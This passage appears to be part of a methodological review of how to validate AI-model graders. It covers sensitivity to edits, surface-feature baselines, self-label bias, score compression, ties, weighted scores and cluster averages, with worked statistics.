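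They then calculated, for each grader, the share of harmless edits that left the verdict the same (S) and the share of real changes that moved it (R). To compare the graders fairly, they asked for a numerical grade and set each grader's cut-off so that S was at least 0.90. On average, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319, so the graders missed about two real changes in three. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56%, and Llama 4 Scout detected 9%. The graders detected 45% of strengthened quantifiers, such as "some" changed to "all", but only 21% of deleted hedges.

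Chen and colleagues call S reliability and R a part of validity. They prove that a grader can have any combination of S and R, and conclude that neither reliability nor validity limits the other. This doesn't contradict the square-root limit, because S is a different quantity from classical reliability. A grader that gives every response a 4 has a perfect S, since no edit changes the score. Classical reliability is a proportion of the variance in scores, and this grader's scores have no variance.

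R isn't a correlation with quality either. A grader that chooses between "acceptable" and "overclaims" by coin toss will change its verdict after half of all edits, so its R would be higher than the seven models' average. Its S would be only 0.5, which is why the paper reports the two together.

The proof holds for S and R as the paper defines them, but Chen and colleagues go too far when they extend it to consistency between repeated readings of the same text. Suppose there are two possible verdicts and each reading is independent. A grader that repeats its own verdict 80% of the time can't change its verdict after more than 80% of edits, however large the edits are. Inconsistency therefore limits sensitivity, much as in the classical formula. Chen and colleagues are still right on the important point that a perfectly consistent grader can give the same verdict after every edit.

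The results cover only overclaiming, and a grader might do better or worse at scoring warmth. The paper's abstract also reports how models respond to prompts that ask for accuracy, but according to the main text, the researchers did not measure this.

### Labels that a length counter can reproduce

Developers usually check a model grader against a public set of labels that record which of two responses is better. Chen and colleagues tested how well such labels can be predicted without any understanding of quality. They trained simple statistical predictors on surface features such as length, punctuation, formatting and short strings of characters. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the predictor chose the response labeled as better. Guessing would get 50%.

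| Label set | Source of the labels | Pairs matched from surface features |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | How the pair was built | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | How the pair was built | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | How the pair was built | 54.7% |

The paper describes this as 55–67% across five public sets, but the range covers only these four. The fifth, HelpSteer2, has ratings of single responses instead of pairs, and the predictor's chance-corrected agreement with its labels was only 0.07.

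RewardBench shows how hard it is to remove this kind of clue. It was designed to stop graders from succeeding by preferring long responses, but the shorter response is correct in 59.7% of the released pairs, so a grader that always picked the shorter response would beat chance.

A model that matches 70% of the MT-Bench votes does little better than a predictor that uses only surface features such as length. The votes could still be right, since a longer answer may be better because it covers more. Chen and colleagues say they can't tell whether the voters liked length itself. The predictor's result is best used as a baseline, and publishing it beside a grader's own agreement figure takes little work.

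### A label that names the author

Information outside the response can also change a score. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models graded sets of 20 story ingredients, each a one-sentence description of an event, character, setting or style. The models had picked the sets from a common pool of 200 ingredients, so no model could recognise its own prose. They graded each set from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, tellability (whether the story is worth telling) and dimensionality (how far the ingredients depend on one another).

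The researchers first collected scores without any labels. For each grader, they then formed 40 pairs, matching a set the grader had picked with another model's set that the grader had scored almost equally. Some sets appeared in more than one pair because each model had picked only 30. The grader then scored every set three times under each of two labels, one calling it "your own selection" and the other attributing it to another language model.

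The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label. The effect ranged from 0.29 points for coherence to 0.57 for dimensionality, where it was roughly a third of a standard deviation. Who actually picked the set made almost no difference (0.02 points). All ten models gave higher scores under the "own" label. Eight of them also gave significantly lower scores when the label named another model than when there was no label, so a panel of these graders could agree closely on scores that were undeservedly low.

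Without labels, seven of the ten models scored their own sets higher than other models' sets. This difference almost disappeared (0.003 points) once Chae and colleagues adjusted for the sets' quality and the graders' severity, and excluded two graders that gave nearly everything the same scores. Some apparent favouritism occurs because good models produce good work and score it highly.

The labelling experiment found smaller effects when repeated with research proposals, scored on scales from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 and novelty by 0.24 but lowered feasibility by 0.12. A developer therefore can't correct for the label by subtracting a constant from every item. Removing the author's name before grading is safer.

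### Users who had read the advertisement

People respond to a description too. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (July 2026), Morabito, McDonald and colleagues gave each of 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models. A web page introduced the model with a randomly assigned description of the actual model, a stronger one or a weaker one. Each person then used the model to create an image, write a job application message and invent funny acronyms.

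Before using the model, participants who had read about a stronger one rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had read about a weaker one. The first group also rated its usefulness and ease of use higher, at 4.21 out of 5 compared with 3.96. Both gaps narrowed after the three tasks but did not close. The quality of participants' work depended on which model they actually used, and the description they had read had no detectable effect.

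The researchers also examined what correlated with changes in each person's ratings. The figures below are standardised coefficients, which here equal correlations.

| | Change in usefulness and ease of use | Change in perceived intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the person's output | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Gain in confidence working with the model | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |

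Neither coefficient for output quality was statistically significant, but these correlations are with changes in ratings, not the ratings themselves. Someone who expects little has more room to be pleasantly surprised, and saying "it exceeded my expectations" is close to saying "I now think better of it".

Output quality was also hard to measure. GPT-5 scored it, and its scores correlated with human raters' scores at about 0.30, as well as the raters' scores correlated with one another. If the output scores had a reliability of 0.30, correcting for attenuation would raise the larger coefficient from 0.11 to 0.20. That is still well below 0.50, so the main contrast probably holds, but the study doesn't show that users ignore quality. The results show that a developer should hide a model's name and reputation from people who rate it, or at least ask them beforehand what they expect.

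### Whether human agreement is a ceiling

A model grader can agree with people better than people agree with one another, depending on who is compared with whom, though developers often assume it can't. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), three trained evaluators rated each of 60 one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with mathematics teachers. For ratings of how well an interpretation preserved nuance, reliability was 0.49 for one person and 0.74 for the mean of three. Under classical test theory, those two figures imply four different expected correlations.

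| Comparison | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| One person with another person | 0.49 |
| One person with the mean of three others | 0.61 |
| An error-free grader with one person | 0.70 |
| An error-free grader with the mean of three | 0.86 |

A fair way to compare a model with a person is to leave out one panel member at a time and correlate both that person's scores and the model's with the mean of the rest. Suppose two people correlate at 0.49 and a model correlates at 0.60 with the mean of a three-person panel. A paper might conclude that the model has passed the human ceiling, but a single evaluator would also correlate at 0.60 with the mean of three colleagues. A model may still beat the person in the fair test, since its scores can contain less random error. An error-free model, meaning one that gives the average score an unlimited number of such people would give, would correlate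 at 0.86 with the mean of three people.

The calculation again assumes that people share only their perception of quality. In the invented panel that rewards length, a model that measured quality perfectly would correlate with each person at 0.63, while one that also shared their taste for length, and made no errors of its own, would reach 0.89. A developer who chose between the two by agreement with people would pick the model that rewards length.

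Chehbouni and colleagues raise the more basic objection that agreement with human ratings is weak evidence of validity if nobody has validated those ratings. Their example is fluency in SummEval, the set of news summaries. The original graders compared five summaries at a time on a scale from 1 to 5, with instructions to consider whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. Later papers that tested models against those ratings used other definitions, other scales or pairwise comparisons. One described the bottom of its scale as "disfluency", a word for a problem with speech. A model could follow the later instructions perfectly and still disagree with the original graders.

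### What validation needs

Changing one feature of a reply at a time shows how that feature affects the score. Padding the reply to the woman to twice its length without adding substance should leave its usefulness score unchanged, while deleting the only sentence she could actually say to her sister should lower it. A grader needs to pass both tests, because one that never changes its scores will pass the first and one that changes them at random may pass the second.

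These edits are hard to write. Chen and colleagues found that their padding often included phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim. Even after a filter removed them, one annotator in three thought that naming something more precisely changed the sentence's claim. The researchers dropped both kinds of edit that added length, so their results don't show how the seven graders respond to padding.

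Researchers can also test a grader on complete responses whose ranking by quality is already known. They can make a good letter worse in a specific way, or pair drafts with revisions that experts agree are better. Some of the differences should be small, because nearly any grader can tell an excellent letter from an insulting one. The ranking must not come from a model similar to the grader, which may share its mistakes.

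Comparing scores with what happens after people use the text is the best protection against a bias that all graders share. For the letter, a researcher could ask a month later whether the woman sent it, whether her sister accepted the refusal, and whether they are still speaking. Readers of a summary could answer questions about the original article. These outcomes depend on much besides the text, so even a valid score may correlate with them only modestly. None of the studies in this section compares scores with such outcomes, which is a serious gap in the evidence.

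Expert review can show why a score is wrong. Han and colleagues read the explanations that a model grader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave for the scores that differed most from people's. When a speaker exclaimed "oh my god, that's a lot", one interpretation described her as astonished. People gave it an average of 4.89 out of 5, but the model gave it the equivalent of 2 for faithfulness because the remark did not explicitly state astonishment. Unlike people, who scored how well an interpretation captured the meaning, the model scored how closely it followed the words.

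### RAND's comparison with experts

In the RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared scores from five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with expert scores. The models graded school essays, biology answers, records of an AI agent ordering DNA, and responses to harmful requests. The researchers treated the expert scores as correct and measured each model's average error as a percentage of the scale.

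Putting the whole rubric into one prompt usually worked best. With GPT-4o, this gave an error of 11.9% on the essays, while splitting the rubric into weighted sub-criteria gave 15.5%. Grading one criterion at a time helped some weaker models with the biology answers, reducing Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%.

The report also gives an example of two models making the same mistake. The researchers had one model write practice essays meant to deserve particular scores, and kept those to which a second model gave the same score. They then used software to search for the prompt that worked best on these essays, but that prompt raised GPT-4o's error on the real essays from 11.9% to 33.3%. Dev and colleagues suggest that the prompt fitted peculiarities of the artificial essays. The error rose despite a human check of the artificial scores.

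They also compared GPT-4.1 with three people without special expertise, a different three for each subject. On the essays, the model's error was 3 percentage points lower than the people's 16%, a statistically significant difference. On biology, it was 1.5 points lower than their 14%, which was not significant. Before the researchers adjusted for differences between individual graders, the biology gap was 5.3 points and significant. With only three people per subject, the results depend heavily on who they were.

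This comparison is fairer than many because it measures the people and the model against the same expert scores. But it doesn't show whether the model is as good as an expert. That would require comparing each expert with the mean of the others, which is impossible for the DNA records because only one expert scored each of them. Also, if the experts shared a preference for long essays, a model with the same preference would look more accurate.

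As with the MT-Bench replies, a small average error doesn't prove that a grader can tell good essays from bad. Suppose the expert scores, on a 1-to-6 scale, follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. A grader that gave every essay the average score would be off by about 0.8 points on average, or 16% of the range, the same error as RAND's nonexperts. The report's baselines were weaker model graders and nonexperts, and a constant score would have been a useful third. On the DNA records, four of the five models had the same error, 18.8%, after the software had rewritten their prompts. That could easily happen if all four had begun to give nearly every record the same score.

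## Ceilings and compressed scores

A grader who gives nearly every response a 4 can have a small average error, but those scores don't help anyone choose between the responses. Scores bunch together for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not fix another. Suppose five replies to the woman with the sister differ in warmth by equal steps, from 2 to 6 on an imaginary scale with no upper limit, but the graders' scale stops at 5.

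| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Reply 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True warmth | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Accurate grader | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Lenient grader | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Grader who keeps to the middle | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The accurate grader gives replies 4 and 5 the same score because the scale has a ceiling, with no higher number for the warmer one. The lenient grader adds a point to every reply, which pushes reply 3 up to the ceiling too. Without the ceiling, the extra point wouldn't affect the ranking. The last grader avoids the ends of the scale, a habit psychometricians call central tendency, so she overrates the coldest reply and underrates the three warmest.

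Five replies may also be equally warm, in which case identical scores are correct. Scores are compressed when they cover a narrower part of the scale than the differences in quality warrant, so a researcher has to know something about those differences before calling scores compressed.

### Finding out why scores bunch together

High scores can mean that the outputs are excellent or that the graders are lenient, and the distribution of scores alone can't show which. In *ConVAWG* (2026), a paper on generating synthetic dialogues about violence against women and girls, four model graders produced 171,155 ratings of nine systems on a scale from 1 to 5. Of these ratings, 57.5% were 5 and 89.3% were 4 or above. For the paper's own system, 75.1% were 5, so two of its ratings drawn at random would both be 5 about 56% of the time. The scores still differed between systems on humanlikeness, where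 the paper's system got a 5 for 50.7% of its dialogues, compared with 41.4% for GPT-5.2 and 27.1% for DeepSeek-V4. Near a ceiling, the share of top scores is often easier to interpret than the mean.

Giving the same responses to another grader helps show whether a pile-up of high scores comes from the grader or the responses. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had four models score the same solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS models used most of the range, while two Qwen3 models, especially the larger one, put most of their scores near 10. The pile-up must therefore come from the Qwen3 graders, not the solutions. A wide spread doesn't prove that a grader is accurate, though, since random scores also spread out.

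Researchers can also keep the grader and change the responses. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, had four open-weight models score reference texts by human writers in 27 languages. Question answers and translations averaged above 4.5 out of 5. The same models' scores spread out more when they graded the output of real systems, so at least part of the bunching occurred because the references were good. The prompt also affected scores. Gemma 3 27B gave the reference answers an average of only 2.29 with the simplest prompt, but it scored in line with the other models under the other prompts.

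A third method is to grade responses that are likely to differ widely. *MAGIC* (Jordan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collected 48 sample essays from practice material for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. Publishers choose such essays to illustrate different scores. Human scores covered the full range, but Gemma 3 12B's scores for individual traits still clustered near the middle, so similarity between the essays is unlikely to explain the clustering. Scores for ordinary essays would probably cover less of the range, whoever graded them.

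The AUROC is a useful statistic for questions with checkable answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* reports AUROCs between 0.907 and 0.934 for the stronger graders. Leniency and a narrow range of scores lower the AUROC only if they create ties.

*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) notes that several studies have found that model graders avoid extreme scores, though almost all of these studies looked at summaries, dialogue or instruction following. The tendency can also vary with the quality being scored, even for one model. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. On humour, 58.7%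 of Jev's scores fell between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 20.4% of the average human scores. On relevance, its scores were more spread out than the human ones.

Some graders exaggerate differences. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a model grader and a human rater ranked code samples similarly (rank correlation 0.77), but the gap between raw and improved code was 2.8 times as large in the model's scores. The comparison used only 20 pairs and one human rater, so it isn't clear whether the model's scores overstated the gap or the human's understated it.

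### When the responses converge

Psychometricians use the term range restriction for the fall in reliability when responses become more alike but the grader's errors stay the same. Suppose a grader's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, and so a variance of 0.25. If the true quality of the responses has a standard deviation of 1, then

reliability = 1² / (1² + 0.5²) = 0.80

If the standard deviation of true quality is only 0.4, then

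reliability = 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.5²) = 0.39

A company could easily see this drop by running the same test two years in a row. If its candidate chatbots range from poor to good in the first year and are all good in the second, the grader will look much worse even though it hasn't changed.

The lower reliability still matters when someone has to choose between responses. If quality and errors are normally distributed, the grader picks the better of two random responses 85% of the time in the first year and 71% in the second.

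A less accurate grader can also appear as reliable as a better one if it grades a more varied set of responses. In Zhu's simulations, a grader with a 10% error rate had a KR-20 of 0.451 on one set of responses, while a grader with a 20% error rate had a KR-20 of 0.457 on a more varied set.

The company could mix some of last year's responses into this year's test without labelling them. If the grader's scores still separate the old responses as clearly as before, the new responses have probably become more similar in quality. If the grader now gives the old responses similar scores too, the grader or its prompt has changed.

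### How often two responses tie

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, measured the instability of scores and the number of ties. They took 5,000 prompts from a public training set that pairs each prompt with a preferred and a rejected response. Twelve model graders scored each response ten times at a temperature of 0.7, on 1-to-5 and 1-to-10 scales.

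For the most consistent models, 70% to 80% of individual scores matched the response's most common score, compared with 40% to 50% for the least consistent. Preferred responses often averaged above 8 out of 10, but Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1 (a model trained for grading) also gave rejected responses average scores between 7 and 8. These averages alone don't show that the models were lenient, because a rejected response may be quite good but worse than the response it was paired with.

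Ties are better evidence of lost differences, because GPT-4 had preferred one response in each pair. Girrbach and colleagues report a strict figure, the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response scored higher, and a lenient figure, which also counts ties as correct. Subtracting the strict figure from the lenient one gives the tie rate, which is 92.6 − 50.1 = 42.5% for Llama 70B on the five-point scale. The last column below shows how often each grader would agree with GPT-4 if a coin toss decided every tie.

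| | Scale | Preferred response higher | Tie | Rejected response higher | Agreement with ties broken at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% | 71.4% |
| Llama 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% | 74.8% |
| Phi-4 14B | 1–5 | 29.4% | 62.2% | 8.4% | 60.5% |
| Phi-4 14B | 1–10 | 42.7% | 39.7% | 17.6% | 62.6% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% | 51.4% |
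| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% | 51.2% |

Going from five points to ten reduced ties for all twelve graders, from an average of 53% to 36%, but the last column shows that this did not always improve agreement. Llama 70B gained 3.4 percentage points of agreement because it scored the preferred response higher in most of the pairs that were no longer tied. InternLM2.5 lost half its ties but gained no agreement, because the extra scale points in effect replaced those ties with random choices.

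Readers can learn little about a grader from its tie rate unless they also know how often it orders the untied pairs correctly. Wider scales are very easy to try, but Gondara and colleagues found that models use only some of the extra numbers. Models' scores also shift when the range changes.

### Slopes, and errors that look like compression

The usual measure of compression is a regression slope, the average number of points a grader's score rises for each extra point on a reference, such as the mean of several human scores. A slope of 1 preserves the differences between scores, and a slope of 0.4 shrinks a one-point difference to 0.4 points. Leniency raises the whole line without changing its slope, as long as no scores reach the top of the scale.

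In the example with five replies, the grader who keeps to the middle has a slope of 0.3, but the ceiling also reduces the accurate grader's slope to 0.8 and the lenient grader's to 0.5. Plotting the scores helps distinguish the two effects, because a ceiling produces a line that rises normally and then goes flat, while central tendency produces a line that is shallow throughout.

Errors in the reference can make a perfectly good grader look compressed. If the reference has reliability ρ, then

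expected slope = slope against true quality × ρ

Suppose a rater gives some essays a 6 and others a 1. A few of the 6s were too high and a few of the 1s too low, so the first group may deserve 5.2 on average and the second 1.8. A grader that scored every essay correctly would therefore seem to pull both groups towards the middle. This is regression to the mean, and it happens whenever someone sorts responses by a score that contains errors and then compares another score with it.

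In Sunkavalli's study of Portuguese essays, twelve models scored the weakest fifth of the essays an average of 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth an average of 216 points below it, on a 1,000-point scale. These gaps suggest severe compression, but Sunkavalli treats them as upper bounds on the compression because each essay had only one human score, which was used both to sort the essays and to evaluate the models.

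Each English essay had two independent human scores, which allowed a better test. Sunkavalli sorted the essays by the first rater's score and compared the models with the second rater, whose errors are unrelated to the sorting. In the example above, the second rater's average for essays the first rater scored 6 would be 5.2, the same as an accurate grader's. If a model's scores still fall further below the second rater's as the essays improve, regression to the mean can't be the reason.

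All eleven models compressed the scores on two of the four essay sets. The median slope of the gap between the model and the second rater was −0.72 on a scale with a 5-point range and −3.28 on one with a 12-point range. The same comparison between the two human raters gave positive slopes. Another set showed no compression, and on the last, which contained long narratives, the pattern reversed, with a median slope of +2.04 on a 25-point range. The single-rater comparison would have exaggerated how much the models compress scores.

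*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) covers 258 essays by learners of English, which GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and two set-ups of Jev graded from 1 to 5 on six traits. The slopes of the models' scores against the human labels ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. The slope of one human rater's scores on the other's was 0.50, so the models' scores look only a little more compressed than people's.

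As Rao and Callison-Burch point out, that comparison makes the models look better than they are. The slope between two raters is only 0.50 because of the raters' errors, and the models were compared with an easier reference, the rounded mean of both raters. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the mean of two raters, each with a reliability of 0.50, has a reliability of 0.67. A grader that fully preserved the real differences between essays would therefore have a slope of about 0.67, or somewhat less because of the rounding. On that basis, the models preserved roughly 45% to 65% of those differences.

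The models also scored more harshly than the human labels. Of the human labels, 36.3% were at level 4 or 5, compared with at most 4.2% of any model's scores. Adding one level to every model score would have raised exact agreement with the labels from 13–30% to 47–60%, compared with 51% for a human rater. This shift was chosen after the results were known, so it would probably work slightly less well on new essays. Most of the disagreement with the labels came from severity, which is easy to correct. The shift doesn't correct the compression, because it leaves the slopes unchanged except where scores hit the end of the scale.

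### Better descriptions, examples and harder prompts

Clearer anchor descriptions may help a grader find the right level without making it use more of the scale. On the learners' essays, every model did best on cohesion, where the descriptions name features that a reader can point to, such as transitional words. The models matched the label for 36% to 45% of essays, close to the human figure of 45%. On grammar, where the descriptions use phrases like "some errors" and "many errors", they matched it for 0.4% to 19%. But the models' slopes averaged about 0.34 on both traits, so the more concrete descriptions did not come with more widely spread scores. This evidence is only suggestive, because Rao and Callison-Burch did not vary the descriptions in an experiment and the traits differ in other ways.

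*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports a more direct test. Claude Opus 5.5 clarified the guidelines of three benchmarks without seeing the human labels, and a panel of five models graded with both the original and revised versions. The clearer guidelines made the models agree more with one another but no more with people. A clearer description of a 5 can therefore lead models to agree on a meaning that the human graders don't share.

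Examples with known scores seem to help more. *MADRAG* (2026), a paper on essay grading, tested several set-ups on cases where at least one human had given the lowest or highest possible score. Splitting the task among several models helped little and made results worse on one essay set. Letting the models debate helped somewhat. The largest improvement came from retrieving human-scored essays and showing them to the model.

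Selecting essays for their extreme scores reintroduces regression to the mean, because some of them didn't deserve those scores. Even an ideal grader would appear to avoid the ends of the scale on this test, and a grader that used the ends too freely would do well. The examples may still be a real improvement, but selecting cases by one rater's score and testing the models against another's would be safer.

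Examples also require scored essays, make the prompt longer and can bias the results. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that models have their own scoring tendencies, such as favouring 4. Reordering the rubric or relabelling its scores had little effect on these tendencies, but the score attached to a reference answer changed the distribution substantially. If a developer shows a model only excellent examples, the scores may therefore still bunch, but in a different way.

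If the responses really are too good for the test, the solution is to write harder prompts. Zhu had to do this with the artificial science answers, because model scores for an earlier version correlated with the correct scores at 0.99 to 1.00, leaving almost no errors to study. For advice, a harder prompt might add that the sister is ill, or that their mother has taken her side.

Harder prompts take a lot of work to write, and their results don't show how a chatbot handles ordinary requests. They also don't help when the grader is too generous. For example, the Qwen3 models gave scores near 10 to attempts at research-level mathematics, and much harder questions would be difficult to find.

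### Using the probabilities behind a score

A probability-weighted score is the mean of all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. It keeps information that is lost when the model writes a single number. Suppose two replies both get an 8, but the model's probabilities for 7, 8 and 9 are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 for the first reply and 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for the second. The weighted scores are 7.8 and 8.2, so the replies no longer tie. If the model gives some probability to tokens that aren't valid scores, the software has to divide the weighted sum by the total probability of the valid scores.

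Girrbach and colleagues compared weighted scores with ordinary scores from 1 to 10. The first two columns of figures give accuracy in choosing the better response, averaged over ten benchmarks, with ties in the ordinary scores broken at random. The last two give the rank correlation with GPT-5 Mini's ranking of responses from 22 models.

| | Pairs, ordinary | Pairs, weighted | Ranking, ordinary | Ranking, weighted |
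|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Selene-1 70B | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Phi-4 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.40 | −0.15 |

Weighting helped the first three models with every comparison, but it did not bring their scores closer to reference ratings from people and GPT-4. Llama's average correlation with those ratings was 0.60 with weighting and 0.61 without, and the other two models changed just as little. Weighted scores from Llama and Selene-1 also stayed in a narrow range. The method separates tied responses, but it does not correct a grader that is lenient or uses a narrow range of scores.

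Weighted scoring failed on Qwen3 14B, where its ranking had a slight negative correlation with the reference. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to poorly calibrated probabilities. Another possible cause is that some models write 10 as two tokens, 1 and 0, so software that reads only the first would treat a likely 10 as a 1. The method also failed completely on Prometheus, a model trained for grading, which didn't follow the instruction to return only a number. Weighted scores are therefore worth checking first on responses whose order is obvious.

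The method needs access to token probabilities, which not every provider offers, and the model has to give its score without reasoning first. Averaging ordinary scores sampled at a temperature above zero gives a similar result without either requirement, but it can take many gradings. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* averaged 64 gradings of each solution when comparing prompts.

### Comparing two responses at a time

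Pairwise comparison also avoids the ceiling, because a grader who would give both replies a 5 can still say which is better. It can also help a grader that uses the scale badly. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Shibata and Miyamura in which comparisons raised Llama-3.1-8B's weighted kappa on learners' essays from 0.021 to 0.633. The starting kappa was near zero, which suggests that the ordinary scores had failed almost completely, so most graders probably have less to gain.

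Similar responses are still hard to separate when graders compare them directly. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites work by Brocai and Becker (2026) showing that graders disagree mostly about pairs with a small difference in quality. These disagreements do limited damage to a ranking, since swapping two nearly equal responses hardly matters. But *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* also found that different models tended to disagree with the human vote on the same pairs, and that a majority of five models did no better than the best one alone. Like a wider scale, a forced choice can turn a justified tie into a random preference, so the grader should be able to call two responses equal.

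Comparing every pair of responses takes a lot of grading, and the results may still not form a ranking, because a grader can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Comparing each response with one fixed response takes less grading and avoids these cycles, but scores can hit a ceiling again. Once every new chatbot beats the fixed response nearly every time, the win rates bunch near 100%, and the researcher has to find a better fixed response.

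### Why rescaling can't separate ties

Rescaling is the easiest remedy because it needs no new grading. Adding a constant corrects leniency or severity, and stretching the scores corrects a shallow slope. If a grader's slope against true quality is 0.4, dividing each score's distance from the average by 0.4 restores the original spread.

Stretching compressed scores to fill the scale also stretches the grader's errors. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1, the slope of scores against true quality is 0.4, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2. Reliability is 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.2²) = 0.80. Dividing the scores by 0.4 raises the slope to 1 and the standard deviation of the errors to 0.5, so reliability is still 0.80. A compressed grader with small errors can therefore rank responses as well as an uncompressed grader with larger ones. The serious loss comes from rounding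 to whole numbers, which turns small differences into ties.

No formula applied to the scores can recover those differences. Rescaling gives every 8 the same new value, and so does converting scores to percentiles. If the lenient grader gives both the joking reply and the plain one a 5, her scores don't show which she liked better. Adding a small random number to each score would break the tie, but it would favour the worse reply half the time.

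The right amount of stretching is also hard to estimate. A slope against one rater's scores is too shallow because of that rater's errors, so dividing by it would exaggerate the differences between responses. A stretch fitted to the English essay sets on which the models compressed the scores would worsen the scores on the long narratives, which the models already spread too widely.

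## Averaging several items into a cluster

Asking several questions about each response and averaging the scores breaks ties that rescaling a single item's scores cannot. One item on a scale from 1 to 5 allows five scores, whereas the mean of five such items allows 21. If the items are grouped under a name such as "helpfulness", their mean is called a cluster average. The mean also has less random error than a single item. For example, if the error in each item has a standard deviation of 0.6 and the errors are independent, averaging four items reduces the standard deviation to 0.3.

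Averaging items to reduce noise assumes that they measure the same thing. Five questions about the warmth of a reply do, so averaging them is clearly worthwhile. Averaging warmth with accuracy combines two different qualities, much as a comfort index combines temperature and humidity. The result may still be useful, but noise reduction is no longer the reason to calculate it.

### One quality or an index of several

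In a reflective cluster, one underlying quality produces the scores on all the items. "Is the tone kind?", "Does the reply acknowledge how the woman feels?" and "Would she feel supported?" all reflect warmth, so a warmer reply should score higher on all three. The usual model is

x_j = λ_j f + e_j

where f is the quality, the loading λ_j is how strongly item j responds to it, and e_j is everything else that affects the item.

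In a formative cluster, the items together make up the thing that the cluster measures:

C = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_k x_k

where the w's are weights. An average of clarity, accuracy, warmth and usefulness is an index of this kind. It works like a cost-of-living index, which can go up because of rent even if the price of bread stays the same.

Items in a reflective cluster should correlate, and dropping one of ten makes the average a little noisier without changing what it measures. Items in a formative cluster, or index, needn't correlate, but dropping one such as accuracy would change what the index measures. To check an index, a researcher has to ask whether the items cover everything that matters, whether the weights are defensible, and whether the index predicts an outcome such as whether the woman sends the letter. Removing the item that correlates least with the others, as a researcher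 might in a reflective cluster, can harm an index because that item may be accuracy.

A reflective cluster must also be distinct from other clusters. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains this with mathematics benchmarks. If MATH and FrontierMath both measure mathematical skill, a model that does well on one should do well on the other (convergent validity). The correlations should also distinguish mathematical skill from other abilities (discriminant validity). One statistic for this, the heterotrait–monotrait ratio, divides the average correlation between items in different clusters by the average correlation within clusters. If the average correlation is 0.60 within both the warmth and accuracy clusters and 0.57 between them, the ratio is 0.95, which means the two clusters are measuring nearly the same thing.

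### What a cluster average leaves out

Suppose one reply gets a 5 for clarity, warmth and usefulness but a 2 for accuracy, because it misstates the law on loans within a family. Another gets a 4 for each of the first three items and a 5 for accuracy. Both average 4.25, although the person who asked could lose money by following the first reply.

*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes how a panel at a global bank scored ten platforms for building AI agents from 1 to 10 on each of nine dimensions. Microsoft and Writer both totalled 63.0 out of 90, but Microsoft scored 8.17 for its support of open protocols and 5.00 for ease of use, while Writer scored 6.86 and 7.57.

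Averaging can also hide changes that cancel out. If a developer rewrites a chatbot's instructions and its average warmth score rises by 0.6 while its accuracy score falls by 0.6, the cluster average stays the same. A reader who sees only that average will conclude that the rewrite did nothing. The problem is worse when the average is a training target, because the system can then learn to improve on one criterion while getting worse on another.

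Averaging also makes a change in one item harder to detect. Suppose five items each have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.5, and a new version of the chatbot raises one of them by a full standard deviation. The average rises by only 0.2. Since the average has a standard deviation of √[(1 + 4 × 0.5)/5], or 0.77, it rises by 0.26 standard deviations. A study would need 15 times as many responses to detect the change in the average as reliably as in the item.

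For k items with an average correlation of r, the general formula is

rise in the average, in standard deviations = 1 / √[k(1 + (k − 1)r)]

The dilution gets worse as the items become more correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, a change of one standard deviation in one item would appear as a change of 0.21 standard deviations in the average. If all five items rose by one standard deviation, the average would rise by 1.29 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.5. So the cluster average is better than any single item for detecting a change in the shared quality, but much worse for detecting a change in just one item.

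### Weights, minimums and thresholds

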